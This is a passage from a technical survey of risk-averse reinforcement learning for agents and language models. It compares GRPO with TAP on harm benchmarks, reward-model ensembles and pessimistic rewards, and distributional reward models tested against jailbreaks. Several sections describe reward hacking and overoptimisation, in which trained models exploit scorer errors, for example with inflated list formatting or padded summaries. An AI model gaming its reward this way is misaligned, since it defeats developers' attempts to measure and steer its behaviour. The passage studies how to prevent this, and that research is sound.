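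| 10 check first | 0.7 | −0.31 | 0.98 |

Under GRPO, acting directly has an average advantage of 0.14, so the agent learns to skip the check. Under TAP, the average advantage is −0.44, so the agent learns to check.

Standardising the rewards keeps the caution from fading as the attempts become more alike. But b = 2 now means two per standard deviation, so the aversion to a loss of a given size changes from group to group. TAP can also discourage checking. If the two harmful attempts had happened to succeed, checking would have been the worst result in the group, so TAP would have given it an advantage of −2.11.

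Dong and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeTask, with 918 training tasks and 377 test tasks. They also adapted CAPE-Bench, where a hidden fact such as a file's owner decides whether an action is allowed. The table shows how often agents caused harm when the hazard was present, in percent:

| Method | SafeTask: Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B | CAPE-Bench: Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
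| Before reinforcement learning | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 | 31.2 | 34.4 | 50.6 |
| Prompt asking for caution | 85.5 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 | 51.4 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 98.6 |
| GRPO with a limit on harm | 99.1 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 91.4 | 71.5 | 67.6 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 25.4 |

TAP agents caused less harm than GRPO agents in every case, and they usually still finished their tasks when there was no hazard. On SafeTask, however, TAP agents caused harm in more than half of hazardous episodes, and for OLMo-3-7B the cautious prompt did slightly better than TAP. All but one of the TAP results come from a single training run.

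GRPO's failure is partly due to the benchmark's design, which includes only tasks where acting directly has a higher mean reward than checking first. Multiplying the penalties by eight barely helped GRPO, and its harm rate on SafeTask was still 94% to 96%. But this is weak evidence against maximising the mean, because an agent that did so would have switched to checking in the database task. There, the larger penalty would lower the mean reward for acting directly by 0.49, and the benchmark's design limits that option's original advantage to 0.30. GRPO barely changed because, as Dong and colleagues explain, its division by the standard deviation cancels most of the increase in the penalty.

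Fixed rules compute the SafeTask reward from the state of the simulated system. This is more reliable than a toxicity classifier, because the rules detect a deleted table however politely the model words its output. The harm figures closely follow the same rules, so the reward already includes every kind of harm the evaluation counts.

In separate tests of general ability, instruction following changed little, but Gemma-3-4B got worse at recognising when none of its tools applied. Its accuracy fell from 51% to 38% on one test of this and from 57% to 42% on another.

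### RiskPO and hard problems

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a risk measure for a different purpose, to keep a model exploring when it trains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A program scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If all the model's answers to a hard question are wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Training on the mean score can also make a model settle too early on a few familiar ways of answering.

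RiskPO groups answers to several questions into bundles and adds up the scores in each bundle. It gives extra weight to the tail, the bundles with the fewest correct answers, and leaves the best bundles out of the update. Ren and colleagues report better results than GRPO in mathematics and coding, again judged by whether answers are correct.

Dong and colleagues point out that when answers can only be right or wrong, entropic risk and the mean favour the same behaviour on any single question, because both rise with the chance of being right. Risk aversion can then change how much the model learns from each question, but not which answers it should prefer, so the risk measure isn't a safeguard against harm here.

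### Bad outputs with high scores

The evidence from the three safety methods supports only the claim that they can reduce the number of outputs the scorer rates as bad. Chaudhary and colleagues say that a single reward model is particularly suitable when it accurately reflects what safety means for the task. If a toxicity classifier misses a veiled threat, the threat never enters the tail, so training doesn't target it, and an evaluation with the same classifier counts it as a success. A smaller α doesn't fix this, as shown earlier for rewards in general.

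None of these experiments tested specifically for harmful outputs among those with high scores. Researchers could train an ordinary and a risk-averse model on the same scorer, then have people examine the responses that it rates most highly. SafeTask would allow an easier test. Researchers could leave one kind of damage out of the training reward but count it in the evaluation, then compare how often GRPO and TAP agents cause it.

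## Language models trained against uncertain reward models

The methods in the previous section each relied on a single scorer. Developers can instead train several reward models and treat each one as a reward hypothesis. If the models disagree about a response, at least one is wrong, so developers can lower the reward for that response during training. This is a form of epistemic risk aversion, and researchers have used it since 2023 against a common failure of RLHF.

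### Overoptimisation and three ensemble rules

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response y to response y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points means 95%.

During training, the language model's responses become less like the ones people compared to train the reward model. The reward model overrates some of the new responses, and training makes those more likely. True quality rises at first, then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. This overoptimisation comes from the same selection effect that misleads offline agents about unfamiliar actions. The penalty for drifting from a reference model limits the problem, but it discourages good unfamiliar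 responses as well as bad ones.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried an ensemble of reward models R₁, …, R_k instead. They compared three ways to turn the members' scores into one reward:

- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score.
- **Variance rule:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

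Suppose five members score two responses:

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar response | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Odd response | 6, 6, 5, 5, −2 | 4 | −2 | −0.6 |

The mean favours the odd response, and the other two rules favour the familiar one. With five equally weighted members, the minimum equals CVaR across hypotheses at α = 0.2, applied to a single response. The minimum exceeds the true reward only if every member overrates the response.

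### What each rule assumes

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from one formula, the entropic risk of the members' scores:

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This is the entropic measure from the first section with b = 1/β. It equals the lowest average an adversary can reach by shifting probability towards the pessimistic members, after adding a penalty for the shift that is proportional to β. A very large β therefore gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula is exactly the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

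The mean therefore assumes that disagreement doesn't matter, the minimum assumes that the most pessimistic member may be right about any response, and the variance rule assumes a normal distribution. The last assumption can fail badly. Suppose eight of ten members score a response 4 and the other two score it −2, so the mean is 2.8 and the variance is 5.76:

| β | Entropic value | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) |
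|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.48 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −2.96 |

At β = 2, the variance rule is too lenient because it ignores that the unusual scores are all low. At β = 0.5, it gives the response a value below every member's score, which no weighted average of those scores could do. The rule can also lower a response's value when members' scores rise. If the eight higher scores rise from 4 to 10 and the others stay the same, the response's value at β = 0.5 falls from −2.96 to −15.44.

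Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the weight of the drift penalty so that developers don't have to tune λ separately, though they allow the two weights to differ. Coste and colleagues used a drift weight of 0.01 in some experiments, for which this suggestion would give λ = 50. A λ of 0.1 worked in the same set of experiments, so the suggested default is much more cautious, at 500 times that value.

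They also show that a Bayesian derivation gives the same formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the value of uncertain responses. The caution therefore comes from choosing to plan against an adversary, not from uncertainty about the reward alone.

### Results with a simulated judge

Measuring overoptimisation requires a true reward. Coste and colleagues used a method from Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. It labels the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models and later scores the results. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the ensemble members had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the language model had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble's five members learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds.

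The first tests used best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest reward is selected. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the mean, the minimum and the variance rule all improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement, the gain was up to about 75%. Using the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, while the other two rules avoided it in both cases. Since the mean also produced large gains, much of the benefit came from averaging out errors, which doesn't require risk aversion.

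The second set of tests used PPO to train the language model. The minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it by themselves. Adding a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, which lowered performance considerably.

The members' disagreement during PPO training helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the language model maximised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. Maximising the mean led the model towards responses that only some members overrated.

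The setup favours ensembles in one respect, because the flipped labels were random. People's mistakes often follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, and every member of the ensemble would learn that pattern.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested reward model ensembles on human comparisons and examined the resulting text. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

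The reward models performed similarly on familiar data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining were each used to pick the best of 16 summaries, their picks differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to share errors, so they scored each other's picks too highly.

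Ensembles with different pretraining were therefore more useful. With the largest reward models, the mean rule and best-of-n selection, the chosen summaries beat the starting model's in the following share of comparisons:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The choice of rule for combining rewards mattered less than the diversity of the ensemble. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others.

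Even the diverse ensembles failed to detect some flaws in the models' outputs. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human data. Training a second model to write better summaries doubled their length. A third model, trained to summarise accurately, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which made errors less likely but also left out information.

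None of the rules can correct an error that every ensemble member shares, which is another case of the missing-hypothesis limit. If every member overrates lists by 3 points, the mean and minimum scores for a list both rise by 3 and the variance stays the same. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when rewards are averaged over an ensemble with a shared bias, the trained policy approaches the best policy for the biased average reward as the ensemble grows.

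Automatic evaluation can also miss reward hacking. One evaluator in *Helping or Herding?* was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. Another evaluator, PaLM 2, was not trained on those comparisons and detected more reward hacking.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that ensembles fail because all members extrapolate the same way far from their training data. They recommend methods that account for distance from that data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this for best-of-n selection with a single reward model. Yu, Wu and Block train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are worse on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward.

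They tested the method on questions with known answers, which avoids the need for a simulated judge. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote 512 responses to each question, and the table shows how often each method selected a correct one, in percent:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
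| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward model, with the best number of responses | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |

The small network had been trained only on responses to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, but the penalty still helped on harder mathematics and on the general reasoning problems in BBH-Hard. It didn't remove overoptimisation on BBH-Hard, where the accuracy of the combined score fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0% as the number of responses grew. On both tests, generating fewer responses would have worked better than using the combined score with 512 responses.

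On those tests, picking the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked even better, because the reward model was so misleading. This depends on typical responses being reasonably good. If the language model usually makes the same mistake, the penalty does not steer it toward a rarer, correct answer.

Accuracy also depended on which features the small network predicted. On GSM8K, with a penalty weight of 0.8, accuracy at 512 responses was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with those of a random network.

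### One response at a time or the whole policy

BROIL first averages a policy's return under each reward hypothesis and then applies a risk measure to those averages. The ensemble rules first combine the members' scores for each response, and training then averages the combined scores. The order can change which policy is chosen.

Suppose two prompts are equally common and an ensemble has two members. One member scores a policy's answers 10 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and the other scores them 0 and 10. The minimum score on each prompt is 0, so the policy's response-level value is 0. Its average score is 5 under both members, so its policy-level value is 5. A safe policy that always scores 3 under both members therefore has a higher response-level value but a lower policy-level value.

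The response-level rule is always at least as cautious, because the average of the minimums can never exceed the minimum of the averages. Whether the extra caution makes sense depends on what the members represent. If one member is right about every prompt, the policy is worth 5 whichever member that is, and the response-level rule rejects it unnecessarily. If each member may be right on some prompts and wrong on others, the policy could be worth 0. An ensemble of five can't represent every such combination, which is one argument for the response-level rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained the success of their per-step rule in a similar way.

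The policy-level rule may also be unfair to some users, because it lets a good answer to one prompt make up for a bad answer to another. This may be acceptable if a score of 0 means a dull answer, but less so if it means dangerous medical advice.

In practice, the response-level rules are easier to use because they produce an ordinary reward that any training algorithm can maximise. But they share the zero-point problem from inverse reward design. Human comparisons show only which of two responses to a prompt is better, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt without fitting the data worse. Suppose two members score responses X and Y as follows:

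| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Member 2, plus 5 | 5 | 8 |
| New minimum | 2 | 1 |

Adding 5 to Member 2's scores changes the winner under the minimum from Y to X, although neither member's ranking of X and Y changes. Y has the higher mean in both cases. Eisenstein and colleagues fix each member's additive constant by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

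Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply pessimism to whole policies and don't need an ensemble. Their method, PET, adjusts a reward model r to minimise

V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + β L(r)

Here V_r is a policy's average score under r, π picks the best of n responses according to r, π_ref is a reference policy, and L(r) measures how badly r predicts the human comparisons. The first two terms lower the score of whatever π has learned to exploit, and the last term keeps r consistent with the data. The constants cancel because both policies answer the same prompts. The margin over π_ref serves the same purpose as baseline regret in BROIL.

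On a summarisation task, best-of-n selection with PET beat human-written summaries in 39.2% of comparisons, up from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model. Xu and colleagues also trained a language model on the PET reward without penalising drift from the reference model. The trained model drifted far but generally did as well as or better than several current methods, which suggests that a large drift isn't harmful in itself. PET's theoretical guarantee holds only relative to policies whose responses the data cover.

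Another approach puts the pessimism into the language models themselves. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and it can overoptimise too. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into separate parts and train one model on each with a cautious version of DPO. Roughly speaking, their method, PEPO, gives each response the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one:

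| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| PEPO | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

PEPO usually picks Z, which is not the most likely response under either member but has a reasonable probability under both. To sample from this distribution, PEPO draws a response from one member and rejects it with a probability that depends on how much less likely it is under the other members. In the example, half the draws are rejected. If the members' distributions barely overlap, PEPO may need many draws to produce a response.

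Barla and colleagues prove that, when the numbers of prompts and responses are finite, PEPO needs only data that cover a good policy. Ordinary DPO needs coverage of every policy it might consider. In their experiments, PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also performed well at 34 billion. Training the ensemble members on separate data makes them more diverse, but each learns from fewer comparisons. They also start from the same pretrained model, so they may still share the kind of error that *Helping or Herding?* found.

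### When people disagree

Some reward models output a whole distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution can mean that people disagree or that the model was trained on too few ratings. Suppose a thousand people rate a joke, and half give it 10 and half give it 0. More ratings won't narrow the spread. If nobody has rated a second joke, an ensemble of reward models may also give it scores between 0 and 10, but a few ratings could show that nearly everyone likes it.

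In the terms used here, the spread for the first joke is closer to aleatoric uncertainty, because the score depends on which person the developer happens to ask. The spread for the second joke is epistemic. Three well-known models treat these cases differently, so a low quantile of their output has different meanings:

| Model | Source of the spread | Meaning of a low quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Unrecorded differences between annotators or their instructions | The score by the least favourable standard |
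| Quantile reward model | Variation in ratings of responses that look alike to the model | A low rating that such a response might get |
| Uncertainty-aware reward model, single | The same, with a normal distribution for each quality | The same |
| Uncertainty-aware reward model, ensemble | Differences between trained models | The score from a pessimistic model |

Only the last row describes ignorance about the reward. *RewardUQ* (2026) also studies this ignorance, using reward models that predict upper and lower bounds to reflect limited training data.

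In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell start from "hidden context", which is anything that affects a comparison but that the reward model can't see, such as who made the comparison and what instructions they had. They state that their reward distributions don't represent uncertainty from limited data, and that the spread can remain even with infinite data.

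They tested the idea on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. For prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, known as jailbreaks, they measured how often the reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. They also measured how often it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts:

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
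|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful answer scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so its score distribution is wide and its low quantile reflects the harmlessness judgements. Using the categorical model's low quantile cut the jailbreak rate by more than half with no loss of accuracy. A standard model trained only on the harmlessness data had a jailbreak rate of 3.7%, but its accuracy of 49.5% made it useless for judging helpfulness. These figures describe the reward models' preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a language model on the low quantile to see whether it resisted jailbreaks.

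A low quantile isn't always a fair way to settle disagreements. One of their examples is a college admissions assistant that can mention Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants is worth 10 to the poorest 20% of students and −1 to the rest, and leaving them out is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning them has the higher average, 1.2, but 80% of students prefer the answer that leaves them out, so a standard reward model ranks mentioning them lower. The 0.01-quantile gives the same ranking, because it is −1 for mentioning the grants and 0 for leaving them out.

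The same preferences also fit a different set of values, in which leaving the grants out is worth −10 to the poorest students and 0 to the rest, while mentioning them is worth 0 to the poorest and −1 to the rest. Every student has the same preference as before, with the same strength, but the 0.01-quantile is now higher for mentioning the grants (−1) than for leaving them out (−10). We can't tell from comparisons alone which set of values is right.

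Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, starts from ratings instead of comparisons. The model estimates 19 quantiles for each of 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, and a second network weights the qualities according to the prompt. Dorka states that the model represents aleatoric uncertainty.

The method combines the qualities by averaging their quantiles at each level, which can hide a conflict between them. If the qualities have equal weights and an answer is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, every quantile of the result is 0.5, so the distribution has no spread. A true mixture would have half its probability at 0 and half at 1. The low quantile therefore does not reliably reveal the kind of conflict that exposed jailbreaks in the previous example.

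Dorka trained one language model on the mean of the reward distribution and another on the average of −exp(−λr), which gives low scores more weight. This is the same idea as entropic risk, although Hahami and colleagues describe the method as optimising low quantiles. The second model had higher rewards at the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25 and about the same mean reward. The same reward model scored responses in both training and evaluation, so people might not have noticed an improvement in the worst responses.

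*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) measures aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. A single model predicts a mean and a variance for each quality it scores, and the variance represents the variability of human preferences. Epistemic uncertainty is measured by the largest gap between the scores of three such models in an ensemble. In the paper's tests, both measures were higher for arithmetic problems, which served as examples of unfamiliar input, so the predicted variance doesn't reflect human disagreement alone.

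They discard or penalise responses with high uncertainty rather than using a low quantile. Without a penalty, a language model trained with PPO beat the starting model in 60.2% of comparisons, and all three penalty thresholds they tried raised that win rate. The strictest thresholds helped less than the loosest because they left too few usable responses. In a related test with DPO, training on all the data made the language model worse, but training on only the less uncertain half made it better than one trained with the recommended reward model. These training tests used the single model's variance, so they don't show what the ensemble's measure of ignorance would have added.

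### Games between language models

Methods can also use preferences directly instead of scores. In a preference game, two language models answer the same prompt, and a preference model gives the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. Each language model usually maximises its average chance of winning. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces this average with a risk measure.

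In the main version, the risk comes from not knowing which response the opponent will write. Suppose answer X has a 60% chance of beating any given response, while answer Y always beats 70% of the opponent's responses and always loses to the rest. Y has the higher average win rate, 0.7 compared with 0.6, but a cautious player chooses X because at α = 0.2 its CVaR is 0.6, while Y's is 0.

Risk aversion complicates the game because one player's risk-adjusted gain no longer equals the other's loss. Horwitz and colleagues prove that a single language model can still find the solution by playing against itself, so a second model isn't needed. They report better safety results against a range of opponents, including on types of harm held out for testing, with no statistically significant drop in the ordinary win rate.

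The same framework can apply a second risk measure across annotators or user groups, outside the measure over the opponent's responses. This nested version would protect a group that dislikes answers most people prefer. Neither version accounts for errors in the preference model.

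## When the choice of uncertainty changes the learned policy

Some language-model methods guard against low-scoring responses and others against unreliable scores, but none of the experiments described so far compared the two on the same model. Such comparisons are scarce elsewhere too. These are the most informative ones:

| Test | What is unknown | Where the risk measure applies | What changed | Same learner and data? |
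|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, white and red grid | Reward | Across hypotheses, or nowhere | The agent went around red cells instead of through them | Yes |
| Javed and colleagues, Reacher | Reward | Across hypotheses, or nowhere | Steps in the disputed area fell from 13.5 to 1.7 | Nearly |
| Javed and colleagues, TrashBot | Reward | Across hypotheses, or over chance | The robot collected more trash | No, both differed |
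| Rigter and colleagues, betting game | Odds of winning | Over both jointly, or over chance in an averaged model | The agent stopped betting freely | Same prior, but only one agent updated it |
| Rigter and colleagues, currency | Exchange-rate model | Over both pooled, or over chance | Very little | Same data, five models or one |
| Eriksson and colleagues, highway | Traffic | Over both nested, or over chance | Crashes fell from 646 to 341 | Same learner, but each agent gathered its own data |
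| Hau and colleagues, river-swim and population | Dynamics | Across models, or over chance | Each kind of caution won on one problem | Same posterior, different planners |
| *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, driving grid | Crash probability | Over chance, with one estimate or a set of them | The agent avoided the shortcut before it had seen a crash | Same data, different account of ignorance |

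Only the TrashBot test compares aleatoric risk aversion with epistemic risk aversion about the reward, and its confounds make it weak evidence. The other two reward tests compare epistemic risk aversion with no risk aversion, so they show that it changes behaviour, but not how an agent averse to aleatoric risk would have behaved.

### When the two aversions agree

For normal distributions, as in 1R2R's formula, CVaR is the mean minus k standard deviations, where k is 1.755 at α = 0.1. Write σ_A for an option's spread from chance and σ_E for the spread of its expected return across hypotheses. An agent averse to chance prefers option 1 to option 2 if

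μ₁ − μ₂ > k(σ_A1 − σ_A2)

An agent averse to epistemic uncertainty uses the same rule with σ_E. At the same α, the two agents choose differently only if the difference in means lies between the right-hand sides of their rules.

They therefore agree if one option has a large enough lead, as careful driving did on SENTINEL's highway. They also agree if the same option has both a much larger epistemic spread and a much larger aleatoric spread. This is common when an agent learns each option's average by trying it, because the standard error after n tries is about σ_A/√n. If the agent has tried every option equally often, the noisiest option is also the one it knows least about.

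Unequal experience breaks this link. Suppose two options both have a mean of 7, and α is 0.1:

| Option | σ_A | Tries | σ_E | CVaR over chance | CVaR across hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar gamble | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 | −10.5 | 6.8 |
| Newer, steadier option | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| The steadier option, much later | 2 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The agent averse to aleatoric risk always picks the steadier option. The agent averse to epistemic risk starts with the gamble, which it knows better, and switches once it knows the steadier option equally well.

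The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric risk aversion also disappears under total ignorance. The decision rule in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* has one setting for CVaR over chance and another for how plausible a distribution must be to be included. If the rule includes only the best-fitting distribution, it is ordinary CVaR. If it includes every distribution, the agent plans for the worst possible outcome regardless of the CVaR setting.

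When one policy is better under every hypothesis, nearly all the measures rank it higher, but averaging the reward functions first can reverse the choice. Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely and a coin flip decides the outcome. Policy X returns 10 on heads and 0 on tails under A, and the reverse under B. Policy Y returns 11 on heads and 1 on tails under both, so it has the better distribution of returns under each hypothesis. But averaging the two reward functions cancels the variation that X has under each hypothesis, so X returns 5 on either flip. At α = 0.5, X's CVaR is then 5 and Y's is 1.

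### When they part

σ_E and σ_A need not be related when the reward is unknown and the agent never observes it. Epistemic and aleatoric risk aversion can then favor different actions when a choice involves a safe-looking action of disputed value, such as Contested in the first section, or a well-understood gamble, such as Gamble. Repeating a disputed action doesn't reveal its value. For example, an agent can drive onto lava a thousand times without learning whether its designer wants it to avoid lava.

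Epistemic and aleatoric risk aversion can also lead to different choices about whether to randomise between actions. In the BROIL example, flipping a coin between actions A and B raised CVaR across hypotheses from 0 to 5. An agent that instead takes CVaR over chance under each hypothesis, at α = 0.5, and averages the results would value either action alone at 5 and the coin flip at 0.

Trained agents don't always behave as this theory predicts. *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on a knapsack problem, in which the agent chooses valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The problem has no randomness, so CVaR over returns should have no effect. Yet an agent trained with α = 0.1 did clearly worse than one trained with α = 1. The learned distributions must have had a spread that the true returns lacked, presumably because of errors during training. Some reported effects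 of aleatoric risk aversion may therefore come from errors in the learned distributions.

### How data changes the comparison

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe the two aversions with a utility function U that penalises low values more than it rewards high ones. One agent maximises the average of U(Z), where Z is the return. The other first takes the expected return under each model and then maximises the average of U(E[Z | θ]). Once the posterior has settled on one model, the second agent simply maximises the expected return, while the first still avoids unlucky outcomes. (They describe the first as sensitive only to chance. But it applies U to chance and models mixed together, so in the terms used here it is a joint measure until the posterior settles.)

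The experiments are less informative than the theory. In a gridworld where entering water carried a 10-point penalty and ended the episode, the ignorance-averse and neutral agents behaved almost identically over about 100 runs. Entering water is bad under either objective, so the task gave the agents little reason to behave differently. In an option-pricing task, entropic risk with b = 0.001 made the agent overly cautious, while b = 0.01 and 0.1 led to roughly neutral behaviour. A larger b should make the agent more cautious, so this result probably reflects unreliable training.

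Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how fast the caution fades. Their agent applies CVaR across models at every step and averages over chance. They prove that its underestimate of a policy's value shrinks on average in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed transitions. Before discounting, the deduction at a state visited n times is roughly

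k · (standard deviation of the next state's value) / √n

With a standard deviation of 10 and α = 0.1, the deduction is about 1.8 after 100 visits and 0.18 after 10,000. If the next state's value is normally distributed, CVaR over chance deducts 17.5 regardless of the number of visits. In simulations of 10,000 to a million transitions, the errors approached the distribution the theorem predicts.

Another experiment tested agents that learn while acting. It used a version of Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid with slippery ice, in which an agent that falls into a hole has an unknown chance of escaping at each attempt. The experiment compared α = 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 over 500 runs. The most cautious setting, α = 0.01, had the least regret when the escape chance was 0.1. When the chance was 0.6 or 0.8, and mistakes were easier to undo, α = 0.2 had the least regret.

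A second test had ten options with unknown average rewards, and the agent saw a noisy reward after each choice. The agent with α = 0.1 had the least regret after about 50,000 choices but the most after 200,000. Less cautious agents, with α = 0.5 or 0.2, beat Thompson sampling.

These comparisons changed the number of models drawn as well as the risk measure. The agent draws 1/α models for each decision, so at α = 0.1 it draws ten, while Thompson sampling draws one. Wang and Zhou point out that drawing more models reduces random exploration. A control that averaged ten draws without CVaR would show how much of the benefit came from risk aversion.

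Offline results fit the same pattern. Chenreddy and Delage trained agents for CartPole and a lunar-landing task on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 transitions, collected by risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse policies. Their methods most clearly outperformed taking the lowest estimate for each action separately when there was little data or when the data came from risk-averse policies.

### Caution fades only where the data are relevant

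A large dataset can still contain little evidence about a particular choice. The classifier in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* measures the evidence about each case by counting similar training examples, giving closer ones more weight. If none of n similar examples belongs to a dangerous class, the largest plausible probability of that class is 1 − c^(1/n), where c is the plausibility cut-off. At c = 0.1, this is 21% for 10 similar examples and 2.3% for 100, however many dissimilar examples the dataset contains.

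Caution can also keep an agent from collecting the data that would make it less cautious. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* tested this in RiverSwim, a chain of states with a tiny reward at the near end and a large one at the far end. With six states, an agent that valued actions by the 0.1-quantile across models stayed near the start and kept collecting the tiny reward. With ten states, agents using the 0.3- and 0.5-quantiles got stuck as well. The 0.5-quantile is roughly neutral, so removing caution isn't always enough, and the agent may need an incentive to explore.

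The same limitation applies more strictly to reward uncertainty, because ordinary experience may contain no information about the reward at all. In Ni and Lai's model, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and comparing two trajectories reduces uncertainty only about the features on which they differ. Suppose the features are mud and lava, and 1,000 comparisons involve trajectories that differ only in mud. With typical settings (λ = 1 and κ = 0.2 in their notation), the uncertainty score for mud falls from 1 to 0.07, while the score for lava stays at 1. An agent should then be almost neutral about mud but as cautious about lava as before.

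### Seeking information while avoiding bad luck

An agent that is still learning may benefit from seeking epistemic uncertainty while avoiding aleatoric uncertainty. It can learn something useful for later episodes by trying an unfamiliar action, but it learns almost nothing from an unlucky outcome when it already knows the odds.

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) builds this into CVaR. The agent looks for a policy with a high CVaR over returns, but first moves some probability from each action's worst outcomes to the best possible return. The amount moved is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action has been tried, so rarely tried actions get the largest boost. Take Gamble from the first section, with a 10% chance of −20 and a return of 10 otherwise, and suppose the amount is 0.5/√n. After 25 tries, the adjustment removes the bad outcome, so CVaR at α = 0.2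 is 10. After 100 tries it is 2.5, and with more tries it approaches the true value of −5. If the observed frequencies match the true ones, the agent switches to Steady, which always returns 5, after 57 tries of Gamble.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the two attitudes more explicitly. It limits the CVaR of a safety cost, but a separate exploration policy chooses the actions during training. That policy uses optimistic estimates of both the reward and the cost's CVaR.

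Ni and Lai take a similar approach when rewards are inferred from human comparisons. Their agent maximises the CVaR of returns under the most favourable reward function that fits the comparisons so far.

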